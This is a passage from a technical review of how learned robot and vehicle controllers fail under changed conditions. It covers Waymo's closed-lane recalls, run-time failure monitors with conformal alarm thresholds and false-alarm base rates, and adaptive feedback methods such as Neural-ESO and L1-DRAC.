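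The problem then returned in a similar form. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a new recall filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and was still working on a remedy. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

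Waymo also says that its cars have far fewer crashes that cause injuries than comparable human drivers. This can be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes are a small part of their driving. To show that a new remedy works, Waymo would need to count encounters with closed lanes as well as miles. If its cars met 300 independent closures without entering one, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per closure, by the rule of three.

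Blaming the training data would be an inference here too. In its report on the June recall, submitted on 2 July, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and did not mention training data. It wrote that the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A lack of varied roadworks in the training data could explain the first failure, but if a car recognised the zone and drove in to avoid something else, the fault would be in how it prioritised hazards. An earlier Waymo recall shows that recognition is not always the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty robotaxi detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on.

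## Can a failure be detected and contained while the controller runs?

Testing cannot cover every condition a controller will meet, so engineers also monitor controllers during operation. A *run-time monitor* is a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when the input looks unfamiliar or a failure seems likely. Unfamiliar inputs and failures don't always occur together. For example, a robot may grip a green cup securely even if the colour is unfamiliar, or be about to drop a full cup that looks familiar.

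Failures on familiar input can be common. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran a version of OpenVLA on five of the simulated tasks it was trained for. It failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal camera images, so a monitor that detected only unusual images would have had little to flag. It failed in none of the runs with altered colours. The paper does not explain this odd result. The runs began from the same states, and a colour change should not prevent 43 failures.

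### What a monitor can measure

A monitor scores each moment of a run, with higher scores indicating more trouble. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine such scores in FAIL-Detect, a system that needs data only from successful runs. This is useful because a controller can fail in too many ways to record them all.

One kind of score is the distance to the training data in a feature space, as in the lookup-table policy's alarm. FAIL-Detect's version compresses the policy's image features, sorts those from training into 64 groups, and measures the distance from the current features to the nearest group's centre. A related score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise. If the noise consists of 100 numbers, their squares should sum to about 100, and rarely to more than 130. An observation that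 gives 300 is probably unlike anything in the successful runs.

Another signal is disagreement among several models, which can also reveal doubtful predictions by a planner. Networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, but running five of them takes five times the computation. FAIL-Detect includes a related method that needs less computation, *random network distillation* (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are accurate on data similar to the training data and get worse as the data become less similar.

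A monitor can also compare successive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, executes eight, and then predicts 16 more. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so a large difference between them is a warning sign. STAC samples 256 plans at each step and statistically compares each set with the previous one. This check can miss a policy that is consistently wrong. For example, a diffusion policy that replays the wrong recording from start to finish might produce plans that always agree with each other.

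The remaining approach trains a classifier on the policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an action. Unlike FAIL-Detect, the classifier needs examples of failure. Mahato and Ren describe SAFE, a 2025 system that trains such a classifier on a VLA's features and tests it on tasks that were not in its training data.

### From a score to an alarm

*Conformal prediction* sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. Suppose an engineer records 99 successful pickups, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next successful pickup happens in the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. The top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the score measures.

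FAIL-Detect lets the threshold vary during the run, because the score may rise at certain moments even in a successful run, such as when the gripper closes. At time t the threshold is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of the successful runs at that time and h_t is a margin. With probability at least 1 − α, a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A score made of random numbers would also flag 5% of successful runs, but it would catch only 5% of failures. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have recorded. With 99 calibration runs, the rate for a particular threshold is typically within about two percentage points of 5%.

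The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. A change in conditions breaks this requirement. If dim light raises the scores of successful pickups as well as failed ones, more than 5% of the successes, and perhaps all of them, will trigger an alarm.

Time steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before. If an engineer sets a threshold that 5% of individual steps exceed, rather than 5% of runs, a 500-step run will have 25 false alarms on average. These could be concentrated in a few runs or spread across all of them, and the 5% rate does not determine which.

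### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of the cup arm's runs will fail, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 runs, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs that will fail | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 runs that will succeed | 495 | 9,405 |

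Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Catching every failure would raise this to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. If 30% of runs failed instead of 1%, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Experiments on monitors usually include many failures, because researchers need failures to detect, so the share of correct alarms is likely to be much higher in an experiment than in use.

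Whether 16% is good enough depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If the arm pauses for ten seconds each time, 590 alarms add a little over an hour and a half of delay per 10,000 pickups, which may be worthwhile to prevent 95 broken cups. If each alarm calls a person from another room, that person may soon stop responding to them.

### FAIL-Detect on towels and pegs

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested their scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square ring on a peg, and on two tasks for a real two-armed robot. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through the run. On the real robot, they pulled a towel out of place after the first fold, or began with the towel crumpled and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In a spill-cleaning task, they replaced the white and grey towels used in training with a green one.

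The monitors were judged by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. A monitor that flags every run gets 50%. With the best failure score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a failure score before seeing the results. No failure score was best in every setting, although logpZO was best most often. If 1% of runs failed, and a monitor flagged 76% of failures and didn't flag 76% of successes, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

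The tests do not measure how much warning the monitors give before a failure. Detection time counts from the start of the run, and the paper compares it with the average length of a successful run. By that measure logpZO was fast, while STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO. But an alarm early in the run can still come after the failure. In the paper's examples, the alarm came when the ring slipped from the gripper or when the robot dropped a hammer. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall 75 centimetres, so an alarm at the moment of the slip can't save it and can only stop the arm from carrying on with an empty gripper.

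On the real robot, a shift in conditions also weakened the conformal guarantee. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most scores did worse when the starting conditions were unfamiliar, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successes. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better. But someone must first know about those conditions and collect successful runs in them, and those runs could equally well be used to train the policy.

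### Warnings from inside OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren asked whether OpenVLA's activations change shortly before it fails. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They recorded one layer's activations at every step, then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that uses a learned weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from other steps.

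The measure of success was the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen step from the last 15 before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other step. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Black rectangle, as in its training | 0.972 |
| Linear probe | Shifted image, absent from its training | 0.689 |
| Disagreement between actions for slightly altered images | Black rectangle | 0.496 |

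The score of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new runs. The training and test runs had the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised runs from training. The score of 0.689 is more informative because the kind of disturbance was new, though the starting states were still the same. It suggests that the probe responds to something more general than the rectangle, which could be a sign of coming failure, poor image quality or how far the task has progressed. Altered colours could not serve as a further test because they caused no failures, so there were no steps before a failure for the probe to detect.

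A high AUROC also does not guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with normal images, and required two steps in a row above it to trigger a warning. The best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run on the same runs that had set the threshold. Some of these warnings may have been right, since the policy often failed with normal images too. But this threshold leaves 5% of those runs' steps above it however good the probe is, so frequent warnings were to be expected. Mahato and Ren call the threshold a calibration rule and not a safety guarantee.

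The reported warning time is also hard to believe. With the rectangle, when the robot did nothing during warnings, the warnings came 182 steps before the failure. The probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, and it gave about ten warnings per run, so the early ones were more likely false alarms than real predictions. The time of failure is uncertain too, because a program assigned it by rules such as "no progress for 25 steps", and nobody checked the results by hand.

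### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a detected failure is to stop, which suits a robot arm above a table. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing helped most policies when the disturbance was temporary. But stopping does not suit a drone in the air or a car in a fast lane, because it requires a manoeuvre that can itself go wrong.

A robot can also ask a person for help. KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model, uses conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible next actions, and the robot asks for help when the set contains more than one. This works well for a robot that can wait for an answer. But a driver at speed needs a warning well in advance, and Tesla's software did not give one in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

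Switching to a simpler controller avoids the wait, but the simpler controller has to work from whatever state the robot is in at the handover. A hand-written rule that lowers the cup to the table works if the gripper still holds the cup firmly, but not if the cup has begun to slip. The backup also needs its own source of information. If glare has blinded the camera, a backup that uses the same camera is no safer. Engineers therefore have to test the handover from the kinds of states in which alarms occur.

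### Detection without a remedy

The most ambitious response is to adapt the controller to the new conditions. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) studied this with a simulated two-legged walker that plans from camera images using a learned dynamics model. To shift the conditions, Zhao made the walker's torso three or five times as heavy as in training.

A separate network turned short sequences of images into embeddings, and the monitor was a simple statistical model of the normal embeddings. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal cases, the monitor flagged over 95% of cases under every change of mass, including torsos of four, six and eight times the normal mass, which had not been used to set it up.

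But knowing that the torso is too heavy does not tell the controller which joint to move differently, or by how much. Penalising plans that led to unfamiliar states did not help, since the planner had no better plan to choose instead. Other remedies damaged the controller's performance in normal conditions:

| Remedy | Change in total reward with a normal torso |
|---|---|
| Train the whole controller further on the new conditions | −20.1 and −49.7 in two sets of tests |
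| Add one learned correction everywhere | −409.9 |
| Add corrections by a coarse rule | −40.1 |
| Add a separate correction for each known shift | +4.7 and −3.6, neither statistically significant |

The last row is Zhao's own method, *local expert growth*, which leaves the original controller unchanged. When the embedding resembles a known shift, a small network (the "expert") adds a correction to the controller's action. It adds nothing when the embedding looks normal. Each expert learns from runs under its own shift, moving the controller's actions towards those taken in the better stretches of these runs and away from those taken in the worse ones.

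The experts raised the walker's total reward by 5.3 to 8.1 points, from about 26. The gains were statistically significant in both sets of tests, but the walker still hardly walked. The same controller scored over 900 with reduced friction or doubled damping, which it could handle.

Detection may also have been easy because the damage was so severe. A walker with a reward of 26 moves nothing like a normal one, so the monitor may have detected the failure rather than the heavier torso. The results for mild shifts fit this explanation. With reduced friction or doubled damping, the walker still walked, and the system classified about 99% of cases as normal. If so, the monitor detects harmful shifts, but only after the controller has failed.

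The embeddings also did not show which shift had occurred. Zhao tried eight methods of distinguishing known changes of mass from new ones, and all did little better than chance. An expert also needs a failure consistent enough to learn from. When Zhao weakened the walker's motors, its reward varied from about 15 to 90 between runs, and the expert trained for that shift lowered the average reward by 17 points, though this drop could be due to chance.

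### Correcting the learned part by feedback

A conventional feedback loop can contain a failure without an alarm. It can run all the time and correct the learned part's errors without judging whether the conditions are familiar.

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, built such a loop for a landing drone. Close to the ground, the air from the rotors pushes the drone up and can keep it from landing. The basic controller, called PD, corrects the height in proportion to the error e and its rate of change. If f is the acceleration caused by the disturbance and f̂ is the controller's estimate of it, the error follows

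ë + k_d ė + k_p e = f̂ − f

where each dot means a rate of change, and k_p and k_d are the strengths of the two corrections. Once the drone has settled, the terms with dots vanish and the error is (f̂ − f)/k_p. Suppose k_p = 10 and the air pushes the drone up by 1 metre per second squared. Without an estimate, the drone settles 10 centimetres from its target. With a network that predicts 0.8, it settles 2 centimetres away. If the ground changes so that the push is only 0.5 and the network still predicts 0.8, the error is 3 centimetres, and nothing in this arrangement will reduce it.

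An *extended state observer* (ESO) estimates the disturbance without learning. It predicts how the drone should move under the current commands, compares this with the measured position, and treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance. This works whatever the cause of the disturbance, but the estimate takes time to catch up. Neural-ESO adds the observer's estimate to a neural network's prediction. The prediction is available immediately, so the observer only has to estimate the remainder, which is −0.3 in the example.

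The researchers trained the network on landings over flat ground. They then put a slope near the landing zone, and finally flew fast figures of eight close to the ground, where the air becomes turbulent. The table gives the average height error in centimetres over five trials or flight cycles.

| Controller | Flat ground | Near a slope | Fast flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD only | 10.95 | – | 4.08 |
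| PD and network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Neural-ESO (both) | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

The observer limited the harm from the network's mistakes, since Neural-ESO did better than the network without an observer in every column. But under both shifts, the observer without a network did better than Neural-ESO. In fast flight, Neural-ESO only equalled plain PD, although the paper describes it as better. Five trials are also very few, and near the slope Neural-ESO's results varied by more than their average. A rival design that replaced the observer with a network became unstable in fast flight and could not finish the course, which is the clearest evidence for keeping the observer.

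The trade-off depends on the network's *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steeply its output may change with its input. The table uses a limit of 1. With a limit of 0.5, the error rose to 0.71 centimetres on flat ground but fell to 0.63 near the slope, slightly better than the observer alone. An engineer who could not test near the slope would have had no reason to prefer 0.5.

The observer also made it safe to collect new data. Retraining on 30 seconds of fast flight added those conditions to the training data and reduced Neural-ESO's error to 0.89 centimetres, less than half the observer's.

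The researchers also proved that the error stays bounded if the disturbance and the commands change at limited rates and the network's Lipschitz constant is small enough for the strength of the feedback. The proof does not limit how far the new disturbance may be from those in training. A faster-changing disturbance gives a larger bound, which fits the poor result in turbulent air. The error can stay within the bound and still be large enough for the drone to hit the ground.

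### A limit on the shift itself

In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) aim for a bound that an engineer can calculate before the machine runs. They start with a known model of the machine and a controller that works on that model. The real machine differs from the model because unknown forces and unknown random noise act on it. L1-DRAC adds a second controller, which predicts the next state, attributes the prediction error to the unknown forces, and cancels a smoothed version of them.

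The feedback is meant to keep the distribution of the real machine's states within a known Wasserstein distance ρ of the model's at every moment of the run. A plan that is safe for every distribution within that distance is then also safe for the real machine. With the earlier Wasserstein bound, the engineer had to guess how large the shift would be.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.1 metres, using the version of the distance that averages squared differences. If we pair the model's states with the real ones to minimise that average, the chance that paired states are more than 0.5 metres apart at a given moment is at most (0.1/0.5)², or 4%. If a planner keeps the model 0.5 metres from every obstacle, the real system therefore has at most a 4% chance of a collision at that moment. The chance over a whole run can be higher.

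The method requires limits on the unknown forces and noise, but not their exact values. The forces may grow at most in proportion to the size of the state, and the noise at most with the square root of that size, with known constants in both cases. The model must also be *contracting*, meaning that any two noise-free runs approach each other at a rate of at least λ.

The strictest condition concerns forces that the motors cannot oppose directly. If a cup is heavier than expected, the arm's motors can push harder, but no motor acts on a cup that is sliding between the fingers. For such forces, L1-DRAC has to rely on the model's own tendency to settle, so it requires

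λ > c · max(Δ, L)

where Δ limits how large these forces can be relative to the state, L limits how steeply they change with it, and c is a known scaling constant. With λ = 2 and c = 1, the condition allows values of 1.5 for Δ and L but not 2.5. In the second case, the unknown forces could drive the machine away from its planned path faster than it returns.

Both methods also depend on measuring the state. A motion-capture system tracked the drone's position, and L1-DRAC's feedback uses the full state. A camera-based policy can fail differently, by choosing the wrong target. If it mistakes a jug for the cup, good feedback will bring the gripper accurately to the jug.
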